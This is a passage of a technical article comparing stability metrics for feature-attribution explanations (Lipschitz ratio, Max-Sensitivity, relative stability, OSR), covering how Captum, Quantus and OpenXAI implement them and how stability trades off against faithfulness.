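In their experiments, every method they tested on handwritten digits was sensitive to small changes, LIME most of all. They also found an altered copy of a dog photograph that looked almost identical to the original and changed the predicted probability only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but its gradient heatmap was very different.

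Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give no ideal value for the ratio and use it only to compare methods. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, a later paper, treats a ratio close to 1 as desirable. Whether a method meets that target depends on the scale of its attributions, since multiplying every attribution by ten multiplies the ratio by ten without changing which features look important. Recording income in thousands of euros instead of euros would also change the ratio. A comparison between methods is fair only if their attributions are on a common scale.

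### Continuity Test

A very similar ratio appeared a year earlier in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017):

max ‖R(x) − R(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖₂

R is the explanation, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute changes instead of squaring them. In the example, the gradient's scores change by 1 + 1 = 2, so its ratio is 2/0.0141 = 141. The ratio for the Shapley values is 1.41. These results exceed the Lipschitz ratios only because the numerator measures distance differently, and the gap can widen with the number of features. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the sum of absolute changes can be up to 224 times the Euclidean distance.

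The paper tests explanation methods on a two-feature function that equals max(x₁, x₂) whenever both inputs are positive. Explanations from two simple gradient-based methods change abruptly where the inputs are equal, while those from deep Taylor LRP, which passes the output back through the network layer by layer, change smoothly.

The formula takes the maximum over all pairs of inputs, so in practice the user has to choose which pairs to try. The paper also describes a test that slides a handwritten 2 across the frame and tracks how each method's explanation changes. An accurate heatmap should move with the digit, so a pixel-by-pixel comparison would record a change even for a method that works perfectly.

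### Max-Sensitivity and Avg-Sensitivity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, drop the division. Max-Sensitivity is the largest change in the attribution Φ within a radius r of the input:

SENS_MAX = max ‖Φ(f, y) − Φ(f, x)‖, over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

The pair in the example gives 1.41 for the gradient and 0.0141 for the Shapley values. A jump in the explanation has a finite size however close it is to the input, so the score stays finite where the Lipschitz ratio does not. BEExAI, another library for scoring explanations, uses Max-Sensitivity for this reason. But the score depends directly on the radius r. Doubling r can double the score of a smooth explanation, so two scores are comparable only if they use the same radius.

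Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed explanation that ignores the input gets a perfect score. Such an explanation also gets a perfect score on the Lipschitz ratio and the Continuity Test.

#### Sampling the maximum

Yeh and colleagues estimate the maximum change in an explanation by randomly sampling slightly altered copies of the input and keeping the largest change. Avg-Sensitivity takes the mean instead. Quantus lists Yeh and colleagues as the source of both metrics, although their definition uses the maximum.

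In this example, the score depends heavily on the size of the noise. By default, Captum adds a random number between −0.02 and 0.02 to each feature and tries 10 copies. A copy flips the gradient if the noise closes the gap of 0.01 between the two inputs, which happens 28% of the time. The gradient scores 1.41 if any copy flips it, but in about 4% of runs none of the 10 does, and it scores 0. With noise of up to 0.006, only 1.4% of copies flip the gradient, so at least one copy flips it in 13% of runs with 10 copies and 94% of runs with 200. With noise below 0.005, no copy can flip the gradient, so it scores 0 however many copies Captum draws.

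Avg-Sensitivity with noise of up to 0.02 would settle near 0.28 × 1.41 = 0.40 for the gradient. An average varies less between runs than a maximum, but the same average could come from a moderate change in every copy or a large change in a few.

#### Differences between libraries

The libraries also rescale the result differently. Captum divides the change by the length of the original attribution, which raises the Shapley values' score from 0.0141 to 0.0200. The benchmarking library attribench first divides each attribution by its largest absolute score, which would make the change 0.0280. Both adjustments remove the effect of scale.

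Quantus has a default noise bound of 0.2, ten times Captum's radius. Its settings include a norm for a denominator, which Yeh and colleagues' definition doesn't have. Its documentation also gives conflicting defaults for rescaling attributions. Rescaling is off in the code signature but on in the description of the setting, so a user who wants to reproduce a published score should set this option explicitly.

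Another setting replaces every attribution score with its absolute value. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), which proposes a way to explain networks by splitting them into simpler functions, reports Quantus scores with this setting on for Max-Sensitivity and off for the other metrics. When the setting is on, a feature whose score changes from 0.3 to −0.3 counts as perfectly stable, even though the two scores represent opposite effects on the prediction.

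#### Lowering the score by smoothing

SmoothGrad is an explanation method that averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input. In the example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 makes x₁ the larger input in 52.8% of copies before the move and 47.2% after it. The attribution changes from (0.528, 0.472) to (0.472, 0.528), so smoothing lowers the Lipschitz ratio from 100 to 5.6. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad is Lipschitz continuous, with an upper bound on the ratio that rises as the model's gradients get larger or the noise gets smaller.

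Yeh and colleagues found that smoothing usually lowered both Max-Sensitivity and infidelity. For gradients on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Max-Sensitivity fell from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, smoothing Integrated Gradients reduced Max-Sensitivity from 0.93 to 0.48 but infidelity only from 0.24 to 0.23. But on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, smoothing left the gradient's Max-Sensitivity unchanged at 1.15. An explanation that Yeh and colleagues designed to minimise infidelity had the lowest infidelity on ImageNet, 0.04, but also the highest Max-Sensitivity, 1.33.

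Sarpong and Commey conclude that the tension is between fidelity at one point and fidelity averaged over its neighbourhood, and that stability and fidelity are not strictly opposed. At (1.00, 0.99), a tiny change in x₂ has no effect on the output, so SmoothGrad's nearly even split describes that point poorly, though it describes the area around it well.

### Consistency

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, reverse the comparison. They measure whether inputs with the same explanation receive the same prediction:

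Consistency(x) = Pr(f(x′) = f(x)), over inputs x′ with e(x′) = e(x)

This metric's score for the whole system is the average of its scores for each input in a dataset the user supplies, with no inputs altered or distances measured. That average equals the accuracy of someone who sees only the explanation and guesses the label at random, in proportion to how often each label occurs with that explanation.

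*DISCRET* (2024), a paper on explaining estimates of treatment effects, describes how to compute the score from a sample. Suppose six loan applicants receive the explanation "high debts", and the bank refuses five of them. For each refused applicant, four of the other five have the same outcome, so the score is 4/5 = 0.8. For the accepted applicant, none of the other five have the same outcome, so the score is 0.

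The max example shows how this metric differs from the others. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model answers "yes" when the larger one exceeds 0.5. Every input with x₁ > x₂ has the gradient (1, 0), but some of these inputs, such as (0.2, 0.1), get a "no". The other 75% get a "yes", so the gradient's consistency at (1.00, 0.99) is 0.75. Shapley values always add up to the model's output, so two inputs with identical Shapley values must get the same answer. Dasgupta and colleagues use this argument to prove that SHAP is perfectly consistent. Integrated Gradients attributions also add up to the output, so they are perfectly consistent here too. Their Lipschitz ratio of 100 doesn't affect this score, because inputs on opposite sides of the flip have different explanations and the metric never compares them.

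The sample estimate of consistency gives a score of 0 to any input whose explanation matches no other, and attributions rarely match exactly. SHAP would therefore score 0 on a sample without exact matches, even though it is perfectly consistent in theory. The user has to group similar attributions before scoring, for example by keeping only the names of the top three features, and the score depends on how coarse the groups are. Dasgupta and colleagues present consistency as a measure of faithfulness, although Quantus lists it under robustness.

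### Relative stability

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, object that two similar inputs may not be similar to the model. They trained a small network to separate two classes of points and found altered inputs that kept their predicted class while the network's internal activity came to resemble the other class. In their view, an explanation should change when the model's behaviour does. They define three metrics, all of which start from the percentage change in the explanation:

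Relative Input Stability (RIS) = max ‖(e − e′)/e‖ / max(‖(x − x′)/x‖, ε)

Relative Representation Stability (RRS) = max ‖(e − e′)/e‖ / max(‖(h − h′)/h‖, ε)

Relative Output Stability (ROS) = max ‖(e − e′)/e‖ / max(‖z − z′‖, ε)

Here h is the activity in one of the network's layers, z is the list of raw class scores, and a prime marks the value for the altered copy. The formulas divide lists entry by entry. The outer maximum runs over altered copies with the same predicted class, and ε is a small constant that keeps the denominator above zero. Despite the metrics' names, higher scores mean less stability.

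In the example, the Shapley values change by 0.01/0.505 = 1.98% and 0.01/0.495 = 2.02%, which gives a Euclidean norm of 0.0283. The inputs change by 1.00% and 1.01%, which gives a norm of 0.0142. RIS is therefore 0.0283/0.0142 = 1.99.

RRS requires a network, and one with a hidden layer of three values, x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₁ and x₁ + x₂, can compute the maximum of two positive numbers. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the output is half the sum of the rest. Before ReLU, the layer's values change from (0.01, −0.01, 1.99) to (−0.01, 0.01, 1.99). The first two values each change by 200%, which gives a combined length of 2.83, so RRS is 0.0283/2.83 = 0.01.

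The output does not change, so the denominator of ROS is ε. With ε = 0.000001, the default for RIS in Quantus, ROS is about 28,300.

The same pair of explanations thus scores 1.99, 0.01 and 28,300. RRS is low because the network's internal activity changed a lot, and ROS is high because the output stayed the same. When the output doesn't change, ROS is the change in the explanation divided by an arbitrary constant, ε. Raising ε to 0.00001 would cut the score to 2,830.

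RRS also depends on the choice of layer. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues use the first hidden layer before ReLU. After ReLU, the second value in the example rises from 0 to 0.01, an infinite percentage change, so RRS falls to 0. The developers of Quantus note that the original paper came without code examples for RRS.

*Rethinking Stability* also includes a flawed proof that RIS can't exceed RRS multiplied by two constants, the layer's Lipschitz constant and the length of h divided by the length of x. The proof treats dividing entry by entry as equivalent to dividing by the length of the whole list, which is not generally true. The inequality fails in the example, where the constants are 2 and 1.41. They would limit RIS to about 0.03, but its actual value is 1.99. The limit held in all the paper's experiments, where it was on average 233% above the measured values.

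#### Division by zero

In the example, the gradient's second score rises from 0 to 1, so calculating the percentage change involves division by zero. The constant ε doesn't prevent this because it applies only to the denominator of the whole fraction. RIS, RRS and ROS are therefore undefined for the gradient, and Integrated Gradients has the same problem. Zero scores are common in practice because a gradient is exactly zero for any feature that has no local effect.

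One fix is to replace the zero with a small constant. With a constant of 0.000001, the gradient's RIS would be about 70 million. Even if the second score had risen only from 0 to 0.001, RIS would be about 70,000, so the least important features would dominate the result.

OpenXAI avoids most of the problem by dividing by the length of the whole attribution:

RIS = (‖x‖ / ‖e‖) × max ‖e − e′‖ / ‖x − x′‖

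This version gives 141 for the gradient and 1.99 for the Shapley values, and it breaks down only if every score is zero. OpenXAI treats RRS and ROS the same way, and its ROS uses predicted probabilities instead of raw class scores. The denominator of ROS is still zero when the output doesn't change. Agarwal and colleagues describe a safeguard against this, but their printed formulas omit it.

Captum's version of Max-Sensitivity divides the change in an attribution by the length of the original attribution. If that length is zero, Captum divides by 1 instead, so the score for that input is an absolute change, while the scores for other inputs are relative.

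### Settings that the user must choose

| Source | Change to the input | Copies per input | If the predicted class changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola | Searched, up to 0.1 per feature | 200, or 40 for LIME and SHAP | No condition in the formula |
| Captum, Max-Sensitivity | Uniform noise up to 0.02 | 10 | No check |
| Quantus, Max-Sensitivity | Random noise, bound of 0.2 | 200 | Check is off by default |
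| Quantus, RIS | Gaussian noise | 200 | Returns "not a number" by default |
| Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues | Gaussian noise of 0.05 | 50 | Excludes the copy |
| Agarwal and colleagues, OpenXAI | Gaussian noise of 0.00001 | 100 | Excludes the copy |

The noise settings in the table range from 0.00001 to 0.2, a factor of 20,000. The same setting can also be large or small depending on the scale of the feature. A change of 0.2 is a fifth of the range of a feature scaled from 0 to 1, but negligible for an income in euros.

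Stability tests can also change inputs in ways other than adding noise. *Source code for evaluator.consistency.RIS*, from DIDSR, a research division of the US Food and Drug Administration, rotates images by default and uses a floor of 0.00001, where Quantus uses 0.000001. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) describes a study of SHAP that shuffled values, inserted medians and added Gaussian noise. It also quotes a narrower definition of stability, under which only unimportant features may change. The move in the example would not count under that definition, because it changes the feature that determines the output.

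According to Quantus' PyPI description, its robustness metrics assume that the model's output stays approximately the same. Max-Sensitivity does not check this by default. Quantus' *Tutorial Handle Changes In Predictions.ipynb* explains how to turn on a check for any of the robustness metrics, but the check covers only the predicted class, so a slightly changed copy of an input that lowers the probability of a refusal from 0.99 to 0.51 would pass. Captum's function can't make this check because it receives the explanation function and the inputs but not the model's predictions.

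### OpenXAI's stability results

Agarwal and colleagues scored six explanation methods and a random baseline on eight tabular datasets, using up to 1,000 test inputs from each. For every input, they made 1,000 slightly changed copies and kept 100 with the same predicted class as the original. They ran the tests on logistic regression models and on neural networks with two hidden layers.

They report the logarithm of the average score. The numbers fit natural logarithms, so a difference of 1 means a factor of 2.7. The noise is so small that each input changes by roughly one part in 50,000, while a random attribution changes by more than its own length. The ratio of these two changes is around 100,000. Its natural logarithm is 11.5, which is within the random baseline's RIS range of 11.47 to 13.11.

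For logistic regression on the synthetic dataset, the logarithm of RIS was 1.17 for Integrated Gradients, 2.49 for the gradient, 9.10 for LIME, 9.35 for SHAP, 9.69 for SmoothGrad and 11.58 for random scores. Without the logarithm, RIS was about 3 for Integrated Gradients, 12 for the gradient, 16,000 for SmoothGrad and 107,000 for random scores. On German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, the logarithm of RIS was −0.78 for Integrated Gradients and 10.01 for SHAP.

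The averages in Agarwal and colleagues' text don't match their tables. They report an average ROS of 1.86 for Integrated Gradients on logistic regression, but its highest value on any dataset in the tables is 1.27. The methods rank similarly either way.

For the neural networks, the RRS scores were as follows. Lower is more stable.

| Dataset | Random | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | Gradient × input | SmoothGrad | SHAP | LIME |
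|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 10.80 | 4.23 | 2.51 | 4.13 | 30.62 | 9.74 | 20.60 |
| German Credit | 12.77 | 3.06 | 1.98 | 3.06 | 11.47 | 11.77 | 11.73 |
| HELOC | 11.52 | 3.00 | 2.03 | 3.18 | 10.85 | 10.54 | 10.32 |
| Adult Income | 12.03 | 3.98 | 1.97 | 4.02 | 13.98 | 12.01 | 9.67 |
| COMPAS | 12.88 | 3.96 | 2.83 | 4.30 | 17.21 | 10.39 | 15.13 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 11.51 | 3.78 | 2.94 | 3.96 | 10.28 | 9.94 | 9.76 |
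| Pima Indians Diabetes | 11.90 | 4.54 | 1.93 | 4.77 | 10.93 | 10.36 | 11.02 |
| Framingham Heart Study | 11.25 | 4.19 | 3.23 | 4.21 | 25.94 | 16.41 | 26.52 |

Integrated Gradients was the most stable method on all eight datasets by this metric, but on just four by ROS, which differs only in its denominator. On German Credit, for example, the gradient was more stable by ROS, scoring 3.24 against 4.34 for Integrated Gradients.

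#### Why SmoothGrad scored so badly

SmoothGrad is designed to make gradients more stable, yet it often scored close to random numbers or worse. *Rethinking Stability*, which shares most of its authors with OpenXAI, had reported earlier the same year that SmoothGrad was the most stable method by RRS and ROS, outperforming the others by 12.7% on average.

The size of the noise is a likely reason, since *Rethinking Stability* used noise 5,000 times larger than OpenXAI's. In the max example, noise of 0.00001 is too small to reach the tie, so the plain gradient scores a perfect 0. OpenXAI's SmoothGrad averages over 500 random copies of the input. If it draws new copies for each input, its attribution varies by about 0.045 between runs on the same input. Dividing that by an input change of 0.000014 gives a Lipschitz ratio of more than 3,000. The ranking reverses for the larger move from (1.00,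 0.99) to (0.99, 1.00), where the gradient has a ratio of 100 and SmoothGrad, calculated exactly, has a ratio of 5.6.

LIME and SHAP also rely on random samples, so the same effect probably raised their scores. The metric would then be measuring how much explanations vary between repeated runs, magnified by the tiny denominator. Agarwal and colleagues set a fixed random seed for every method, but that does not guarantee that an input and its altered copies share the same random draws. The two papers also use different formulas and different SmoothGrad settings, so noise may not explain the whole reversal.

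Sampling error can't explain the scores far above the random baseline. On the synthetic dataset, SmoothGrad's average RRS was about 400 million times that of random numbers. A random attribution already changes by more than its own length, so a much higher score requires an original attribution of almost zero length, which makes any change relatively huge. A few inputs with such attributions can determine the average. The reported standard error for this score is 1.00 on the logarithmic scale. If Agarwal and colleagues converted it in the usual way, by dividing the standard error by the mean, a single test input supplying almost the entire average would produce that value. *Rethinking Stability* compares its three metrics by their medians, which one extreme input can't dominate.

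## Whether instability is the fault of the explanation or of the model

A stability metric records how far an explanation moves when the input moves a little. To treat a large movement as a defect of the explanation method, one needs a further argument, which papers rarely set out in full:

1. Similar inputs deserve similar explanations.
2. Two inputs are similar if their numbers are close.
3. A model responds in the same way to inputs whose numbers are close.
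4. Therefore, if the explanation changes between two close inputs, the explanation method is at fault.

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* states the first premise, that if two data points are "nearly equivalent", the explanations of their predictions should be too. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give two reasons for it. First, an explanation that is valid around a point should stay roughly constant near that point. Second, people may want to use the explanation in place of the model to predict what happens to slightly different inputs, which works only if the explanation holds for those inputs. In both reasons, stability matters only as a sign of how well an explanation describes a neighbourhood.

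### Stable explanations can be wrong

Yeh and colleagues concede that a constant explanation gets a perfect stability score. A defender of stability metrics can answer that stability is necessary but not sufficient, and that a faithfulness metric will detect the constant explanation. The model max(x₁, x₂) is a harder case because its explanation can change and still be correct.

At (1.00, 0.99), the gradient is (1, 0). Suppose a tester lowers x₁, then x₂, then both, each time by the same amount, and computes the infidelity, which is the average squared error of the attribution's predictions. The table compares the gradient with an even split of (0.5, 0.5), which would be the same on both sides of the tie.

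| Size of the change | Infidelity of the gradient | Infidelity of the even split |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0 | 0.000004 |
| 0.5 | 0.080 | 0.040 |

For small changes, the gradient is exactly right and the stable explanation, the even split, is wrong. The even split does better when changes are large. For example, lowering x₁ by 0.5 lowers the output by only 0.01, because x₂ becomes the larger input, but the gradient predicts a fall of 0.5. Whether the flip is a defect therefore depends on the size of the changes the explanation is meant to describe.

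Yeh and colleagues construct a function of two features, a and b, in which this happens repeatedly. The output rises only with a in one narrow band of the plane and only with b in the next. At (20, 11.9), the output is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0), so b appears irrelevant. But raising b to 15.9 raises the output to 18. The gradient predicts no rise, while an explanation that gives each feature a weight of 0.5 predicts the rise exactly.

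They also prove a result that helps to assign the blame. Let A be the largest average change in the attribution's predictions as the input moves within a small radius. Let B be the largest change in the model's output over the same moves, and B′ the corresponding change around the inputs that the tester has altered. If A is larger than B + B′, then somewhere within the radius

infidelity ≥ ((A − B − B′)/2)²

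An explanation that changes much more than the model does must be wrong somewhere nearby. In the max example, suppose the radius is just large enough to reach (0.99, 1.00). When the tester makes changes of 0.5, A is 0.33 and B and B′ are each 0.014, so the infidelity must reach at least 0.023 somewhere within that radius. When the changes are 0.005, A is only 0.003, and the result gives no reason to fault the gradient.

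### Close inputs can differ to the model

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, dispute the other two premises. They argue that inputs that look alike to a person, or are numerically close, may not be alike according to what the model has learned. When they added random noise of up to 0.05 to the pixels of an example image, the model misclassified about half of the copies. With noise of up to 0.06, it misclassified 85%. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.04, it classified only about 25 of 1,000 copies correctly, although the copies were still close to the original.

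An explanation should change when the model's decision does, so if an altered copy of an input gets a different predicted class, a change in its explanation is not evidence against the explanation method. Such copies can still enter a stability score if the software doesn't check the predicted class, as with Quantus' default settings. OpenXAI discards them, but this doesn't address copies whose predicted class stays the same while the model's confidence drops sharply.

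#### Output similarity-based robustness

Kiourti and colleagues propose a metric called Output Similarity-based Robustness (OSR). They count x̃ as similar to x if it satisfies two conditions:

|F(x) − F(x̃)| ≤ δ and ‖x − x̃‖₂ ≤ ρ

F is the model's raw score for the class it predicts for x. OSR is the average Euclidean distance between the explanation of x and the explanations of similar inputs, so a lower value means more stability.

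To find similar inputs, they use a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network, the generator, produces images and another, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real ones. They train a separate GAN for each test image, using about 1,500 copies of it as the real examples. Extra terms in the generator's loss, the quantity that training minimises, are meant to keep the model's output close to its output for the original image. Training takes about 46 seconds for a small colour image from CIFAR10 and three minutes for a chest X-ray. Training GANs for 1,000 images would therefore take about 13 hours for CIFAR10 or 50 hours for X-rays, not including the time to compute explanations.

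The printed loss does not match the definition. If d is the amount by which the class score falls, F(x) − F(x̃), the extra term is |d − δ| when d is below δ and zero otherwise. Kiourti and colleagues show images generated with δ = 5, which gives the following penalties.

| Fall in the class score | Similar by the definition? | Printed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 5 |
| 3 | Yes | 2 |
| 5 | Yes | 0 |
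| 8 | No | 0 |

As printed, the term gives a large penalty to an image with exactly the same output as the original and none to an image beyond the bound. A generator that minimised this term alone would push the class score at least 5 below the original's. To match the definition, the term would have to be zero up to the bound and rise beyond it. Another printed term is meant to preserve the predicted class, but it contains only the outputs for the generated image and does not refer to the original class. Kiourti and colleagues report that their generated images stay within δ, so the code may be right and the formulas misprinted. Anyone reimplementing the metric from the paper would need to correct the formulas first.

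The bound is also loose. If the other class scores stay the same, a drop of 5 in the predicted class's score can lower its probability from 99.9% to 87%. Kiourti and colleagues chose a large δ to cover as many images with the same predicted class as possible. They also leave the distance limit ρ out of the GAN's training and rely on the copies of the original to keep the generated images close. The images look alike, but some are not close numerically.

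#### Well-trained and badly trained models

Kiourti and colleagues argue that a metric that measures only the explanation method should rank methods in the same order however well the model has learned its task. They trained two networks on each of three datasets, stopping one of each pair after only one or two passes through the training data. They then compared OSR with an older sensitivity metric, defined as the largest difference between the input's explanation and those of nearby training examples with the same predicted class.

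| Dataset | Accuracy, well trained | Accuracy, badly trained | Example of a changed rank under the older metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 69% | SmoothGrad rises from second to first |
| CIFAR10 | 83.9% | 56.9% | Integrated Gradients rises from last to fourth |
| Chest X-rays | 94.5% | 76.5% | Guided backpropagation falls from third to last |

OSR ranked the methods in the same order for both networks on every dataset. This is good evidence that the choice of neighbours affects the older metric, but weaker evidence that OSR isolates the method's contribution to instability from the model's. OSR does not rescale attributions, so a method whose attributions are ten times larger gets an OSR ten times higher on any model. These differences in scale could keep the ranking fixed even if the methods' real stability changed between networks.

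A good robustness metric should not always rank explanation methods in the same order. The gradient of a linear model is constant, so no method can be more stable on that model. On a network with many kinks, the gradient may be among the least stable methods. A fixed ranking would hide this difference, which depends on both the method and the model.

#### Equal outputs from different computations

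Requiring similar outputs does not fix the problem in the max example, because two inputs can produce the same output for different reasons. The outputs at (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00) are identical, so the pair meets the output condition for every δ. OSR would count the flip in the gradient against the explanation method, even though the gradient is correct at both points.

A better way to test whether a model treats two inputs alike is to make the same changes to both and compare how its output changes. Raising x₂ by 0.005 has no effect on the output at the first point but raises it by 0.005 at the second. Relative Representation Stability, which divides the change in the explanation by the change in the network's internal activity, partly captures this difference, but its result depends on which layer is used.

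*Beyond the Veil of Similarity* (2024) expects similar explanations for inputs with similar meanings, rather than for inputs that are numerically close. This may suit photographs in which an object moves or turns, since many pixels change but the subject does not. However, the paper's metric scores the model and the explanation method together. If a network relies on the background in one photograph and the object in the next, the score will be poor even if the method identifies both correctly.

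### Whether stability costs faithfulness

Smoothing is another way to find the source of instability. Averaging should make an explanation more faithful if the fluctuations come from errors in the method, since it removes some of those errors, but it should erase real information if they come from the model. Studies have found both effects.

#### Evidence of a trade-off

In the experiments by Kiourti and colleagues, SmoothGrad ranked second for stability but had the lowest fidelity of any method. Integrated Gradients and gradient × input showed the reverse pattern. The fidelity metric sets random groups of pixels to a baseline value and checks whether the fall in the model's output correlates with each group's total attribution. For MNIST, each group contains 392 of the 784 pixels, and the baseline is black.

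This metric puts SmoothGrad at a disadvantage for a reason unrelated to stability. SmoothGrad reports a rate of change, while the other two methods report total contributions. For the model 2x₁ + x₂ with input (0, 1), setting x₁ to zero changes nothing, and setting x₂ to zero lowers the output by 1. Integrated Gradients gives (0, 1), which matches these changes exactly, but the gradient and SmoothGrad both give (2, 1), which ranks the features in the wrong order for this test. Most of an MNIST image is already black, so the same mismatch can affect hundreds of pixels. Yeh and colleagues recommend comparing the two kinds of explanation separately.

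Agarwal and colleagues found almost the opposite on logistic regression models. SmoothGrad scored a perfect 1.000 on all six comparisons with the known answer for the HELOC credit data, and at least 0.999 for Adult Income, while its relative stability was close to that of random scores. This doesn't refute a trade-off either, because the gradient of a logistic regression model keeps the same proportions everywhere, so smoothing can't change the ranking of the features.

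Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that SmoothGrad involves a trade-off in which an explanation may become less faithful as it becomes more robust. They support the theory with experiments on six explanation methods and four network architectures. They say they are the first to introduce this trade-off, although *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* had already identified one between the accuracy and the robustness of heatmaps.

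*On the Complexity Faithfulness Trade off of Gradient Based Explanations* (2025) gives the underlying reason. SmoothGrad removes fine detail by explaining a surrogate, a smoothed version of the model. It averages the gradients over noisy copies of an input, and this average equals the gradient of the model's average output over those copies. SmoothGrad's explanation is therefore exact for the averaged model but only approximate for the original. If a bank made its decisions with the averaged model, smoothing would not make the explanation less faithful.

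#### Evidence that smoothing can improve both

Yeh and colleagues prove that smoothing makes an explanation at least as stable, by Max-Sensitivity, as the original explanation is on average over the smoothed area. For infidelity, they prove a conditional limit:

infidelity after smoothing ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) × average infidelity before smoothing

C₁ is small when the model's response to changes varies little across the area relative to the size of the explanation's errors. C₂ is small when those errors point in different directions and cancel on averaging. If C₁ is 0.04, the denominator is 0.6, so the limit guarantees an improvement on the average when C₂ is below 0.6. When C₁ and C₂ are both small, most of the fluctuation comes from the explanation method rather than the model.

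The theorem as printed allows C₁ to be as high as 0.71, but its limit on infidelity makes sense only when C₁ is below 0.25. At C₁ = 0.5, for example, the denominator is −0.41, which makes the limit negative, but infidelity is an average of squares and cannot be negative.

In Yeh and colleagues' main experiments on images, smoothing with a radius of 0.2 usually improved both infidelity and Max-Sensitivity. When they increased the radius from 0.1 to 2.0 in a further experiment on MNIST, Max-Sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then rose. Yeh and colleagues and Tan and Tian can both be right, because a little smoothing removes errors but too much of it removes the model's real behaviour.

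Results for another method, MeTFA, depend on the choice of metric. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) reports that applying MeTFA to two heatmap methods, ScoreCAM and RISE, slightly worsened their standard faithfulness scores but greatly improved their scores on "robust" faithfulness metrics, which the paper itself introduces.

Lower infidelity does not guarantee a more useful explanation. Yeh and colleagues built images with a picture of a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. They trained one model to rely on the picture and another on the caption, then asked 16 people to use explanations to work out which half a model used.

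| Explanation | Infidelity | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Smoothed gradient | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Explanation designed to minimise infidelity | 0.00 | 0.88 |

Participants gave 32 answers for each method, so smoothing produced one more correct answer, and they still did about as well as guessing. The last explanation helped them much more, but Yeh and colleagues had designed it around the question participants were asked, which was whether the model depended on the left or right half.

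#### Changing the model instead

Tan and Tian also prove that the robustness of an explanation is determined by that of the model, so a robust model provides robust explanations "for free". This depends on what "robust" means, because steady outputs don't guarantee stable gradient-based explanations. For example, the output of max(x₁, x₂) never moves further than the input does, but its gradient jumps where x₁ = x₂. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) connects stable attributions to smoothness in the model's gradients.

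Yeh and colleagues derive a simple version of this connection. If a model's curvature, the rate at which its gradient changes, is at most L near an input, then the gradient changes by at most L × r within a radius r, and its infidelity has an upper limit proportional to L². Lower curvature therefore tightens the limits on both instability and infidelity. A linear model has no curvature, so its gradient is perfectly stable and faithful.

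Yeh and colleagues compared an ordinary MNIST network with one that had gone through adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to cause mistakes. The gradient's Max-Sensitivity fell from 2.32 to 0.21 and its infidelity from 2.42 to 0.36. The 2.32 figure is suspect, because they say they rescale every explanation to length 1, and two such explanations can't differ by more than 2. Their main results give 0.56 for the ordinary network. Even from 0.56, the score falls by more than half with no change to the explanation method, so much of the original instability must have come from the model. But the bank can't use adversarial training to fix the explanation of an old decision, because the stable explanation describes a different model.

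### When a change in rank matters

Even if everyone agreed on which inputs are similar, they could still disagree about which explanations are similar. Some studies compare rankings of the features instead of their scores. Top-k intersection, for example, is the share of the k highest-scoring features that two explanations have in common.

Kiourti and colleagues report two criticisms of this practice. They credit Kamath, Deshpande and Balasubramanian with showing that existing metrics respond to random input changes that don't accurately reflect the robustness of the explanation method, and Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues with the complaint that ranking metrics "unfairly penalize attribution changes". Suppose four features score 0.252, 0.251, 0.249 and 0.248, and a tiny edit to the input reverses their order. The two explanations share none of their top two features, yet their cosine similarity,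 which is 1 for attributions with identical proportions, is above 0.9999. Ranking metrics can similarly penalize an image's explanation if a one-pixel-wide line of high scores moves sideways by one pixel.

Chen, Guo and colleagues take the opposite side in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*. They object that numerical distance diverges from human perception, and propose measuring the stability of the top features. Their view is persuasive when people see only those features. If the bank's letter gives the applicant two reasons, the reversal above replaces both, even though the scores hardly moved.

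The max example also gives a different result when explanations are compared by the order of their features instead of by distance. Shapley values looked a hundred times more stable than the gradient by distance, but their scores of 0.505 and 0.495 swap places, so the top feature changes for both methods. Either comparison is fair if it matches what the user receives, but when scores are nearly tied, a study should set a margin below which a change of order doesn't count.

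### Stability for people who act on explanations

Defenders of stability metrics reply that a person who acts on an explanation needs it to hold under small changes, whatever causes the instability. An applicant whose reasons for refusal change after a correction of €50 can't plan around them, even if the model's basis for the decision really did change.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that how robust an explanation needs to be depends on its purpose. They consider an image classifier that uses both the object and irrelevant background noise, where the influence of the noise varies from image to image. Someone debugging the classifier needs an explanation that includes the noise, while someone trying to understand the objects needs the influences that persist across similar images. In the second case, they argue, the explanation may need to be more robust than the model.

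The reply is strongest when the user will make a large change. Suppose a bank's risk score is the larger of two numbers, 1.00 for debts and 0.99 for credit history. The gradient correctly gives all the weight to debts. If an applicant lowers her debt number to 0.60, her risk score falls only to 0.99. The Shapley values, which divide the weight almost evenly, would have shown her that both numbers mattered. However, she needed an explanation that held over the range of changes she could make, and stability alone does not ensure that.

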